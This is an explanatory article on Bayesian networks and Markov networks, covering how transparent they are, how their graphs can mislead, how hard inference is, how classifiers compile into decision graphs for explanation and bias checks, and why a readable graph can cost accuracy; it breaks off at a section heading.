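# Bayesian networks and other graphical probabilistic models: how transparent they are and what that costs in accuracy

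## Graphical probabilistic models and what transparency means

A graphical probabilistic model, or graphical model for short, represents a probability distribution over many variables with a graph and a set of small local functions attached to it. Each node stands for a variable, such as a disease, a symptom or the state of a valve, and each link stands for a direct dependence between two variables. The best-known kind is the Bayesian network, whose links are arrows that never lead from a node back to itself. Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) gave these models much of their formal basis, and people have since built them for medical diagnosis, fault detection and risk assessment.

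Part of the appeal of Bayesian networks is that a person can find out what each number in them stands for, which is harder to do with the weights of a neural network. How useful this is, and how much predictive accuracy is lost, depends on how "transparent" and "accurate" are defined, and the literature defines both in several ways.

### From a joint distribution to a network

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Anyone who has it can answer any probabilistic question about those variables by adding up entries. But a full table for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one fewer than the number of combinations because the probabilities sum to one. Twenty variables need 1,048,575. In *Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization*, a review that argues for these models, Mihaljević, Bielza and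 Larrañaga (2021) point out that such a table soon becomes too large for a computer's memory, that no expert could make sense of it, and that no realistic dataset could supply reliable estimates for all its entries.

Conditional independence makes the problem manageable. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if learning Y does not change the probability of X once one knows Z. In symbols, p(x | y, z) = p(x | z) for all values. In an invented medical network from the review, age affects the risk of a stroke and a stroke affects the risk of paralysis. Once one knows whether the patient has had a stroke, learning the patient's age does not change the probability of paralysis.

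The route from this idea to a network takes two steps. The product rule of probability lets one write any joint distribution as a chain, in which each variable depends on all those before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because the arrows of a Bayesian network form no loops, one can always list the variables so that each comes after its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. The network then assumes that each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything else that does not lie downstream of it. All the earlier variables other than the parents therefore drop out of each term, which leaves the factorisation that defines a Bayesian network:

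p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any distribution over them, because it leaves out no dependencies. Bishop therefore argues in *Graphical Models*, a chapter of his 2006 machine learning textbook, that the missing links carry the information. When the variables are discrete, each term on the right is a conditional probability table, which lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

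In a small invented example, a pump develops a fault and a pipe leaks, each with probability 0.1 and independently of the other. Either can set off an alarm. The graph has one arrow from the fault to the alarm and one from the leak to the alarm, and the alarm's table has four rows.

| Pump fault | Leak | Probability of this combination | Probability that the alarm sounds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
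| yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.0810 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.0810 |
| no | no | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |

The last column sums to 0.18, the overall probability of an alarm. The table can also be used to reason from effect to cause. The two rows with a pump fault contribute 0.0909 of the 0.18, so an engineer who hears the alarm and knows nothing else should put the probability of a pump fault at 0.0909 / 0.18 = 0.505. Calculations of this kind are called inference.

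This network needs six numbers (one for the pump, one for the leak and four for the alarm), only one fewer than a full table. The reduction is greater in larger networks. If no variable among twenty has more than three parents, each variable's table needs no more than 2³ = 8 numbers. The whole network then needs at most 143 numbers, rather than 20 × 8 = 160, because the first three variables in the list cannot have three parents.

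### Networks without arrows

Some dependencies have no natural direction, and for these there is the Markov network, a graphical model whose links carry no arrows. Its formula is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) ∏ φ_c(x_c)

where c runs over groups of variables that all link to one another, each factor φ_c is a function that gives a non-negative score to every combination of values within its group, and Z is a normalising constant. Z is the sum of the whole product over all combinations of all the variables, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

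Ermon Group's *Markov random fields*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives an example of four voters whose friendships form a ring. Each pair of friends gets a score of 10 if both vote yes, 5 if both vote no and 1 if they differ. Each of the sixteen possible outcomes has a total score equal to the product of its four pair scores, and these totals add up to Z = 11,327. Four yes votes have a total score of 10,000, so their probability is 10,000 / 11,327, or about 0.88.

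These scores are hard to interpret because a factor in a Markov network measures the strength of a coupling, and its effect on actual probabilities depends on every other factor. Within one pair, "both yes" has twice the score of "both no", but the two friends both vote yes about fourteen times as often as they both vote no, because the rest of the ring pushes in the same direction. By contrast, each row in a Bayesian network's table is a conditional probability regardless of the rest of the network. The Ermon Group's notes list difficulty of interpretation among the drawbacks of Markov networks, along with the difficulty of computing Z, which can require a sum over exponentially many terms.

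### Where the graph and the numbers come from

An expert can supply both the graph and the probabilities. A plant engineer, for example, could draw the two arrows into the alarm and state the six probabilities from experience. An algorithm can also learn both from data. Learning the graph from data is called structure learning, and Mihaljević and colleagues describe two main approaches. Constraint-based algorithms run statistical tests of conditional independence and leave out the link between any two variables they find independent given some set of others. Score-based algorithms start from some graph and repeatedly add, remove or reverse an arrow as long as this improves a score, which typically rewards fit to the data and penalises the number of parameters.

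Filling in the tables is simple by comparison, at least when no values are missing, because it only requires counting. If the records include ten occasions with a pump fault and no leak, and the alarm sounded on nine of them, the estimate for that row is 9/10. Most practitioners add a small constant to each count so that rare combinations do not produce probabilities of exactly zero or one. With a constant of 1, the estimate becomes (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.83.

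Many models combine the two sources, and their results suggest that transparency can reduce accuracy. *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks* (2025) took the graph from medical knowledge and the tables from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and compared the result with a network learned wholly from the data. The learned network predicted better, but its links did not match medical knowledge of the diseases. In *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), an algorithm learned the graph from environmental data under restrictions meant to keep it simple, including a limit of three parents per variable. Lifting one restriction on the arrows raised the mean log-likelihood (the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the data, where higher is better) from −137.89 to −123.35. This improvement in fit may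 not fully carry over to new cases.

A neural network also gets its numbers from data, but nobody assigns those numbers a meaning. In the Bayesian network, the entry 0.9 in the row "pump fault, no leak" is the chance of an alarm in that situation, and an engineer can check it against the log. A weight between two hidden units of a neural network has no such meaning. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, even leaves every prediction unchanged. After training, researchers may search the network for parts that correspond to recognisable concepts, but they may not find any.

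Bishop notes that the hidden variables in a graphical model may also lack a physical interpretation, since a modeller may add them only to build a complicated distribution from simple pieces. If a Bayesian network has many such variables, a reader can look up its probability tables and still not know what the entries mean.

### Three senses of transparency

The most widely used vocabulary for this subject comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three senses in which a model can be transparent:

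- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every step that leads to the prediction.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the learning procedure behaves, for instance because they can prove that it settles on a single solution.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models under the same headings, but definitions vary between papers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a long survey by Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), nests the three properties, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. It also shifts the meaning of algorithmic transparency from the training algorithm towards the process that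 turns an input into an output. Lipton's version is more useful, because a model can have one property without another. Mathematicians completely understand how a linear model is trained, yet if its inputs are heavily engineered features, no one can say what its coefficients mean.

Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A person can easily simulate the pump network, whose whole calculation fits in a table of four rows, but not a network with twenty variables and 160 numbers. In large networks, exact inference can be infeasible even for a computer. Lipton likewise argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, despite the reputation of trees and rules for clarity. He adds that size can refer to the whole model or to the work needed for a single prediction. A large decision tree may be too big to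 grasp as a whole and still be easy to follow from root to leaf for one patient.

Bayesian networks have their best claim to transparency in decomposability, which, unlike simulatability, survives as the network grows. A person can inspect the alarm's table without knowing anything about the other nineteen variables. Arrieta and colleagues count Bayesian models as transparent in all three senses, but note that they can lose simulatability and decomposability if their variables are overly complex or cumbersome. A table for a variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows, and although each row has a meaning, nobody will read them all. Lipton also warns against taking readable parameters at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The same caution applies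 to a conditional probability, because its value depends on which parents the modeller includes.

Mihaljević and colleagues call the learning procedure transparent because it mainly consists of searching over graphs and fitting distributions. One can follow every step, but by Lipton's stricter test the procedure is only partly transparent. Filling in the tables by counting gives one answer when the data are complete, but when values are missing, the usual method does not guarantee the best solution. A greedy search over graphs, which stops when no single change improves the score, can also end at different graphs from different starting points. This problem is more familiar from neural networks, where *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists the lack of a unique solution among the things that hurt transparency.

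The review supports the value of Bayesian networks with a series of applications, several of them by its authors. In one, 42 neuroscientists classified 320 brain cells, and the researchers learned a separate network from each expert's choices. Comparing the networks showed where the experts disagreed. For example, one expert's network gave a 47% probability that a Martinotti cell is "ascending", while another's gave 83%. A classifier for the cell types reached up to 89.52% accuracy in a study that also repeated the task on subsets that excluded cells the experts disagreed about. In another application, a network learned from the questionnaires of 488 patients with Parkinson's disease translated one quality-of-life scale into another. It got 71% of the labels right, better than several other methods, and used only 14 of the 39 questions. Another network monitored the laser treatment of steel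 cylinders. It passed 93.8% of normal sequences and caught 78.1% of the subtlest simulated defects and all of the others.

In these cases, people extracted information from Bayesian networks that they would have struggled to get from an opaque model. The cases were chosen as illustrations, without a systematic comparison of accuracy, so they do not show how often this happens or how much accuracy is lost.

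### Understanding, and explanations added afterwards

Transparency is a property of the model, while understanding is what a reader can correctly conclude or predict after inspecting it. Understanding has to be measured, and there is no agreed way to do so. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes the lack of a standard protocol and describes a study in which researchers showed people mathematical formulas and counted their correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the output.

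The format of a number can affect how well users understand it. Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw results as probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies ("9 out of 10 times"). Conditional probability tables use probabilities, the format that did worse. Mihaljević and colleagues concede that the direction of an arrow in the graph can also confuse untrained users when it has no causal meaning. Specialists don't always know what their networks imply either. In *BayesL*, Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025) present a formal language for questioning and verifying Bayesian networks because, they argue, analysts otherwise rely on improvised queries that can leave hidden assumptions undiscovered.

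Transparency also differs from post-hoc explanation, which leaves an opaque model unchanged and adds an account of its predictions. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Both keep the opaque model's accuracy, but their weakness is that the explanation is separate from the model it describes. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, review the criticism that such methods only approximate the model near one input, and that small, deliberate changes to the input can make them misleading. Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations until people like them may end up with plausible but false ones.

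The literature on Bayesian networks has used "explanation" differently since the days of expert systems, to mean tools that display the network itself or trace in words how a finding changed a probability. Such tools make the model easier to read and do not replace it with another model. Leonelli (2026) relies on this difference in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, which suggests placing a Bayesian network between a large language model and the decisions of an organization such as a benefits office, so that the reasoning is open to inspection from the start. The proposal is an outline of an architecture, with a worked scenario and a list of unsolved problems.

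### What "accurate" means

Whether transparent models predict less accurately is disputed, and will have to be settled by measuring their accuracy. A transparent model's accuracy loss is how much worse it predicts than the best available model on the same task. The size of the loss depends on the measure used, and four measures are common.

Zero-one loss is the share of cases that a model puts in the wrong class. Log loss is the average, over all cases, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The loss for a single case is 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For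 example, if a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

The pump network shows how far these can disagree. Suppose three predictors estimate the probability of a pump fault, with only the alarm as evidence. The first ignores the alarm and always gives 0.1. The second uses the network's correct probabilities, 0.505 when the alarm sounds and 0.011 when it does not. The third is overconfident and gives 0.99 and 0.01, respectively. Each predicts "fault" when its probability exceeds 0.5.

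| Predictor | Zero-one loss | AUC | Log loss | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.325 | yes |
| Network (0.505 or 0.011) | 0.098 | 0.905 | 0.175 | yes |
| Overconfident (0.99 or 0.01) | 0.098 | 0.905 | 0.461 | no |

The three predictors have almost the same zero-one loss, although the constant predictor misses every fault and the other two miss only about 9 in 100. AUC shows that the constant predictor is worthless, but it is the same for the network and its overconfident copy because it depends only on the order of the cases. Log loss ranks the overconfident predictor last, behind even the constant predictor, which does not use the alarm. An engineer who believed the overconfident predictor's 0.99 and dismantled the pump at every alarm would find nothing wrong almost half the time. On calibration alone, a predictor that uses only the average fault rate gets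 a perfect score.

A comparison that reports only the share of correct classifications can make a transparent model and an opaque one look equally accurate even when the probabilities that a doctor or engineer would act on differ widely. The choice of measure matters most where one kind of error does much more harm than another, because zero-one loss counts all errors equally.

All four measures require only predictions and true outcomes, and Lipton doubts that this is enough. He describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. This pattern was correct in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Using it would have improved the model's score on further records from the same hospitals. But if anyone had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that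 had kept them alive.

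## What the graph shows and what it hides

A reader who knows three patterns of arrows can tell from a Bayesian network's graph, without arithmetic, which facts are relevant to which others. All three occur in the full version of the invented network of age, stroke and paralysis from the review by Mihaljević and colleagues. That version adds neuronal atrophy (a wasting of nerve cells), whose risk depends on age, and dementia, which either atrophy or a stroke can cause.

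- In a chain (age → stroke → paralysis), information passes along the arrows until someone knows the middle variable, here the stroke.
- In a common cause (dementia ← stroke → paralysis), information also passes until someone knows the middle variable. Paralysis points to a stroke and therefore to dementia, but if the doctor already knows about the stroke, the paralysis is no further evidence.
- In a common effect (atrophy → dementia ← stroke), the path carries nothing at first. It opens when someone learns about the effect.

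### Explaining away

The common effect is the least intuitive of these patterns. In the pump network, a pump fault and a leak are independent, so learning only that there is a leak leaves the probability of a fault at 0.1. The alarm raises it to 0.505. If the engineer then finds a leak, only the two rows of the table with a leak remain possible. They contribute 0.0099 with a pump fault and 0.0810 without one, so the probability of a fault drops to 0.0099 / 0.0909 = 0.109.

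| What the engineer knows | Probability of a pump fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 |
| A leak | 0.100 |
| The alarm | 0.505 |
| The alarm and a leak | 0.109 |
| The alarm and no leak | 0.909 |

This drop is called explaining away because the leak already accounts for the alarm. Without a leak, a pump fault raises the chance of an alarm from 0.01 to 0.9, a factor of 90. With a leak, a fault raises it only from 0.9 to 0.99, a factor of 1.1, so the alarm is only weak evidence of a fault. People tend to revise their estimates too little in such cases.

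Indirect evidence of the effect is enough to open the path between its causes. Suppose the engineer is away and relies on a colleague who reports an alarm 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A report raises the probability of a fault to 0.339, and learning of a leak then lowers it to 0.108.

### d-separation and the Markov blanket

The rule known as d-separation combines the three patterns and covers graphs of any size. A set of known variables Z blocks a path between X and Y if either of these conditions holds somewhere along it:

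- The path runs through a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in Z.
- The path runs through a common effect, and neither the effect nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and they are conditionally independent given Z whatever numbers the tables contain.

Two paths connect atrophy and paralysis in the dementia network: atrophy ← age → stroke → paralysis, and atrophy → dementia ← stroke → paralysis. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, the path through age is open and paralysis is evidence about atrophy. Knowing the patient's age closes that path, and the path through dementia is already closed, so atrophy and paralysis become independent. If the doctor also learns that the patient has dementia, they become dependent again, because paralysis is then evidence of a stroke, which may account for the dementia.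 Knowing whether the patient has had a stroke closes both paths.

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Anyone who knows the values of all of these can ignore the rest of the network when predicting the variable. The blanket of paralysis is just the stroke. The blanket of the pump fault contains the alarm and the leak. The leak has no arrow to or from the pump fault, but explaining away makes it relevant. The Parkinson's network that needed only 14 of 39 questions came from an algorithm that searches for the Markov blankets of the variables it has to predict.

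### Reading a graph without arrows

Markov networks have a simpler rule. If every path between X and Y passes through at least one known variable, X and Y are independent given the known variables. There is no exception for common effects. A variable's Markov blanket is its set of neighbours. Call the four voters in the ring A, B, C and D, in order. A and C are independent given both B and D, but knowing only B is not enough, because A and C are still connected through D.

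The simpler rule can express less. No Markov network can show that a pump fault and a leak are independent until the alarm sounds. To draw the pump network without arrows, a modeller has to link the fault to the leak, so the graph no longer shows that they are independent.

Links also differ from correlations. Suppose X, Y and Z are the temperatures of three rooms in a row, that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and that the graph is the chain X — Y — Z. If neighbouring rooms have a correlation of 0.8, X and Z have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which most people would call strong. The partial correlation, which measures what remains of this once Y is known, is

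(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0

The graph therefore has no link between X and Z. A diagram with a line for every strong correlation would connect all three rooms, so it would not show that heat passes from X to Z only through Y.

For Gaussian variables, the graph can be found by inverting the correlation matrix. The inverse has a zero wherever two variables have no partial correlation given all the others, and so no link. In this example it is

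| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 |
| Y | −2.22 | 4.56 | −2.22 |
| Z | 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 |

The zeros are easy to read, but the other entries are not. The entry for X and Y is negative although the two temperatures rise together. Reversing its sign and dividing by √(2.78 × 4.56) gives the partial correlation, 0.62.

The factors of a Markov network are harder still to interpret, because they are not unique. In the voters' ring, where two yes votes score 10 and two no votes score 5, we can double every A–B score in which B votes yes and halve every B–C score in which B votes yes. All sixteen probabilities stay the same, because the two changes cancel in every product. But A and B now score 20 for two yes votes and 5 for two no votes, while B and C score 5 for both. Someone reading the new factors would think that A and B strongly favour yes and that B and C have no preference,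 although all the linked pairs behave alike. A conditional probability table does not have this problem, since the distribution and the graph fix its entries (except in rows for combinations that never occur).

### What an arrow does not establish

Data alone rarely justify reading an arrow as a cause, though that reading may be right when an expert has drawn the graph from knowledge of the mechanism. In a network with only the pump fault and the alarm, an arrow from fault to alarm needs probabilities of 0.1 for a fault, 0.909 for an alarm given a fault and 0.099 for an alarm without one. An arrow from alarm to fault needs 0.18 for an alarm, 0.505 for a fault given an alarm and 0.011 for a fault without one. Both networks give the same joint distribution, so no number of records is enough to tell them apart.

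Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same common effects, counting only those whose two causes have no direct link. In the dementia network, only the two arrows into dementia are fixed by this rule. Reversing some of the others gives paralysis → stroke → age → atrophy, and the new network would fit any dataset just as well. An algorithm could therefore draw an arrow from stroke to age without making a statistical error.

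Algorithms can use common effects to recover the directions of some arrows. Mihaljević and colleagues describe how the PC algorithm, the standard constraint-based method, does this. If two variables are independent on their own but become dependent given a common neighbour, both arrows must point at the neighbour. With enough records of faults, leaks and alarms, the algorithm would therefore point both arrows at the alarm.

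This only works if the records are complete. Suppose the plant logs only the occasions when the alarm sounded. In that log, 10.9% of the occasions with a leak also have a pump fault, compared with 90.9% of the occasions without a leak. An algorithm that learned from the log would link leaks to pump faults, and a reader might conclude that leaks protect pumps. The link would come entirely from how the plant selected its records.

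Unmeasured variables cause similar trouble. Suppose two alarms monitor the same pump, which has a fault with probability 0.1. Each sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there isn't, independently of the other. If nobody records the fault, learning that one alarm has sounded raises the probability that the other has from 0.135 to 0.617. A structure-learning algorithm then has to draw an arrow between the alarms, even though unplugging one would have no effect on the other.

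Leaving out a variable can also make a simple graph unreadable. A disease with ten yes-or-no symptoms that are independent given the disease needs ten arrows and 21 numbers. If the disease is left out, every pair of symptoms stays dependent whatever is known about the others, so an exact network needs 45 arrows and 1,023 numbers. This is one reason to include hidden variables, but the modeller then has to justify what they stand for.

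Even a correct link doesn't show how strong the dependence is. If a leak raised the probability of an alarm only from 0.9 to 0.901, the arrow would look the same as it would for a much larger effect, and with enough data an algorithm might well include it. A missing link in a learned graph can also be misleading. If we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, the record is independent of each coin taken alone. An algorithm that starts by testing pairs will therefore find no links, although the two coins together determine the record. d-separation guarantees that the independences visible in the graph hold in the distribution, but the distribution can have others that the graph does not show. A distribution with no such extra independences is called faithful to the graph, and the PC algorithm relies on faithfulness.

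A node's label can also mislead readers about what the data measure. In the study of brain cells described earlier, the variable "interneuron type" recorded what neuroscientists called each cell. At least 35 of the 42 experts agreed on the type of only 29 cells, and for 67 other cells no type got more than 15 votes. The researchers who trained a classifier treated each cell's most common label as the true one. A probability of 0.9 for "Martinotti cell" in such a network is therefore a prediction of the label most experts would choose, which may not match a natural kind of cell.

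Size is also a problem. Software can collapse part of a large graph into a single node until the user expands it, or colour the arrows to show whether a parent raises or lowers the probability of its child. These tools help with navigation, but they do not shorten a table with a thousand rows or reduce the number of paths a reader has to check for d-separation.

### Why readable parts do not make a readable whole

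Even with a small, correct graph and short tables, working out what the network implies can be very hard. The direct way to find the probability of one variable given some evidence is to add up the joint probability over every combination of values of the unobserved variables, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

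Writing a logic puzzle as a Bayesian network shows why. The puzzle has a hundred yes-or-no variables and several hundred conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Deciding whether any assignment meets all the conditions is a hard problem called satisfiability. In the network, each variable has no parents and is true with probability 0.5. Each condition is a node with three parents and a table of eight rows, seven containing a 1 and one containing a 0. A final chain of nodes, each with two parents, checks whether all the conditions hold. The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

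The largest table in this network has eight rows, and anyone could explain any entry in it. But a reader who understood every table would still not know whether the last node could ever be true.

Inference on real networks is often easier than this. Variable elimination, which sums out one variable at a time in a chosen order, works well on many of them, especially when the graph is close to a tree. The usual alternative is approximation, although Mihaljević and colleagues note that it is also NP-hard in general. The simplest version generates random cases from the network and keeps those that match the evidence. It would discard 82% of the cases for the pump alarm, and almost all of them for evidence that occurs once in a million cases.

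In *Sum-Product Network Decompilation*, Butz and colleagues (2019) describe Bayesian networks as highly interpretable but generally intractable. They note that sum-product networks can answer a wide range of queries efficiently but are typically harder to interpret, and they propose a method for converting sum-product networks into Bayesian networks.

### Compiling a classifier into a decision graph

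Part of the problem can be avoided if the network only has to make yes-or-no decisions. A Bayesian network classifier calculates the probability of a class and answers "yes" if this reaches a threshold. Its decisions form a function from the inputs to yes or no, which can be studied separately from the probabilities behind it. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, showed how to convert a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent once the class is known, into a decision graph that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, extended the method to some tree-shaped networks and used the graphs to explain individual decisions.

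Their running example is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no inputs. The prior probability of admission is 0.3, so the odds start at 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, and the classifier admits an applicant whose final odds are at least 1. Each input multiplies the odds by a factor, which follows from the error rates that the example assumes:

| Input | Factor if yes | Factor if no |
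|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| Good grades | 8.8 | 0.034 |
| First application | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| Passed the entrance exam | 2.7 | 0.71 |

Compilation takes the inputs one at a time, adds a branch for each answer, and merges branches that will lead to the same decisions from then on. With the inputs in the order of the table, it goes as follows:

1. An applicant with work experience and good grades has odds of 36. Two bad answers to the remaining questions would only reduce this to 9.6, so the branch ends in "admit".
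2. An applicant with neither has odds of 0.0006. Two good answers would raise this to only 0.006, so the branch ends in "reject".
3. An applicant with work experience but poor grades has odds of 0.14. Only two good answers will bring this above 1, so the rest of the branch is "admit if this is a first application and the applicant passed the exam".
4. An applicant with good grades but no work experience has odds of 0.17. Again only two good answers are enough, so the algorithm merges this branch with the one in step 3.

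The result has five question nodes, while a full tree of the four questions would have fifteen. It is also equivalent to a rule that is easy to remember. The classifier admits applicants with both work experience and good grades, and those with only one of the two if they are first-time applicants who passed the exam. Nobody could see this rule by looking at the network's eight conditional probabilities.

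The decision graph discards the probabilities. After compilation, an applicant admitted with a probability of 0.56 is indistinguishable from one admitted with a probability of 0.997. Anyone who needs calibrated risks, as doctors often do, still has to use the original network.

### Asking for reasons

Compiling a classifier makes it possible to say precisely why it made a decision. Shih and colleagues look for a set of an applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other characteristics are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any one were left out. Later papers call this a sufficient reason. An applicant with all four advantages has three sufficient reasons for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a passed exam; or good grades, a first application and a passed exam. An applicant who has work experience and is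 applying for the first time, but has poor grades and failed the exam, has only one sufficient reason for rejection, which is the poor grades and the failed exam together.

On real data the reasons get longer. The same researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives using 16 of their votes, with 91.0% accuracy, and compiled it into a graph of 630 nodes. For one Republican, the classifier's decision had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which involved nine votes. The researchers also computed a weaker explanation by keeping the member's no votes fixed and finding the fewest yes votes that were enough for the decision. Three yes votes were enough, on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. This explanation is easier to take in, but it guarantees less because it holds only if the no votes stay the same.

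Darwiche and Hirth (2020) pointed out in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that the 2018 method can miss some sufficient reasons. They compute the "complete reason", a single logical condition that covers all the sufficient reasons for a decision. Given a suitable decision graph, this takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even when there are too many individual reasons to list. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) and later work build on the same condition to also find what would reverse a decision. For the applicant with all four advantages, no single change is enough, but losing both work experience and good grades would lead to rejection.

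Darwiche and Hirth also use reasons to test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature. They call a classifier biased if any of its possible decisions is biased.

In their example, a classifier admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the exam, they are male, or they come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and is a man from a rich town. He has two sufficient reasons for admission, grades with gender and grades with home town. Both include a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission is unbiased because one of her sufficient reasons, grades with the exam,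 includes no protected feature. Her other reason, grades with home town, still proves that the classifier is biased. A sufficient reason is minimal, so home town cannot be left out of it, and some pair of applicants who differ only in home town must get different decisions. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a biased classifier from a single unbiased decision.

Missing a sufficient reason can change whether a decision looks biased. For example, a classifier might answer yes if X and Z hold, or if Y holds and Z does not. In a case where all three hold, the sufficient reasons are "X and Z" and "X and Y". If Z is protected and the algorithm misses "X and Y", the decision will look biased, although changing Z would not alter it.

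A more basic limit is that the test considers only the features someone has marked as protected. If a classifier does not use ethnicity but uses a postcode that closely tracks it, the test finds nothing unless the auditor has also marked the postcode.

### The cost of compiling, and what checks have found

Shih and colleagues prove that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, for which ordinary inference is easy. But it only has to be done once, and many questions then take little computation to answer. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended the approach to Bayesian network classifiers more generally, and Shih's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), reports how long compilation took.

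A classifier for printer faults, taken from a network of 76 variables with 16 observable symptoms, took 21 seconds to compile into a decision graph. The graph showed that in one case three observations were enough to guarantee the diagnosis "printer offline": the icon was greyed out, the problem was repeatable and the graphics were not distorted. A classifier for students' physics skills, with 24 inputs, took more than three hours to compile, although its graph had only 47 nodes. The largest example, with 38 inputs, took about 25 hours and produced a graph of 22,508 nodes, which a computer can use to answer queries but no person could read.

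Engineers can also use a compiled classifier to check general rules, as *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) proposed. Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, translate the decision graph into a logical formula and have a solver search for a case that breaks the rule. If the solver proves there is no such case, the rule holds for every possible input. Compiling took 4.5 seconds for a network of 20 variables and 280 seconds for one of 76, and each check then took at most a few seconds on average.

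Their trial on loan applications suggests that such checks are needed. They trained ten Bayesian networks on credit records with twelve variables and wrote eleven rules, each describing a group of applicants whom a network should always judge creditworthy. Of the 110 combinations of network and rule, only 17 passed. Five networks broke every rule, and the best one kept seven. The researchers also checked whether one type of financially sound applicant could lose approval as their assets increased. Three of the ten networks allowed this, including the one that had kept the most rules. Since the researchers wrote the rules themselves, some failures may be due to flawed rules, and ten networks trained on one dataset are a small sample. Still, these were small networks of the kind usually considered transparent, and their accuracy did not reveal the failures. The network that kept seven rules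 classified 72.30% of test cases correctly, while the most accurate, with 72.43%, kept only one.

Researchers have since applied the same treatment to models that are not transparent. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile neural networks with two-valued units. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compile random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Exact explanations from a compiled graph are therefore not unique to Bayesian networks, although neural networks can be hard to compile in full. In a thesis, Shih compiled a small image classifier only for inputs close to particular pictures. This showed that changing three or fewer of the 256 pixels in one handwritten zero could never make the classifier label it an eight. Of the roughly 378 billion pictures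 possible with up to six changes, 0.005% were labelled an eight.

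## Why a readable graph can cost accuracy in theory

A Bayesian network with an arrow between every pair of variables can represent any discrete distribution, so with unlimited data it would predict as well as any model could. But it needs as many numbers as a full joint table, too many for anyone to read or fill in. If one of twenty yes-or-no variables is the class to predict, the other nineteen can take 524,288 combinations of values. 10,000 records cover at most 2% of these, leaving the network no data for predicting the class in the rest. Modellers therefore leave out most of the links, and any loss of accuracy comes from this restriction rather than from Bayesian networks as such.

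### What a missing link can do

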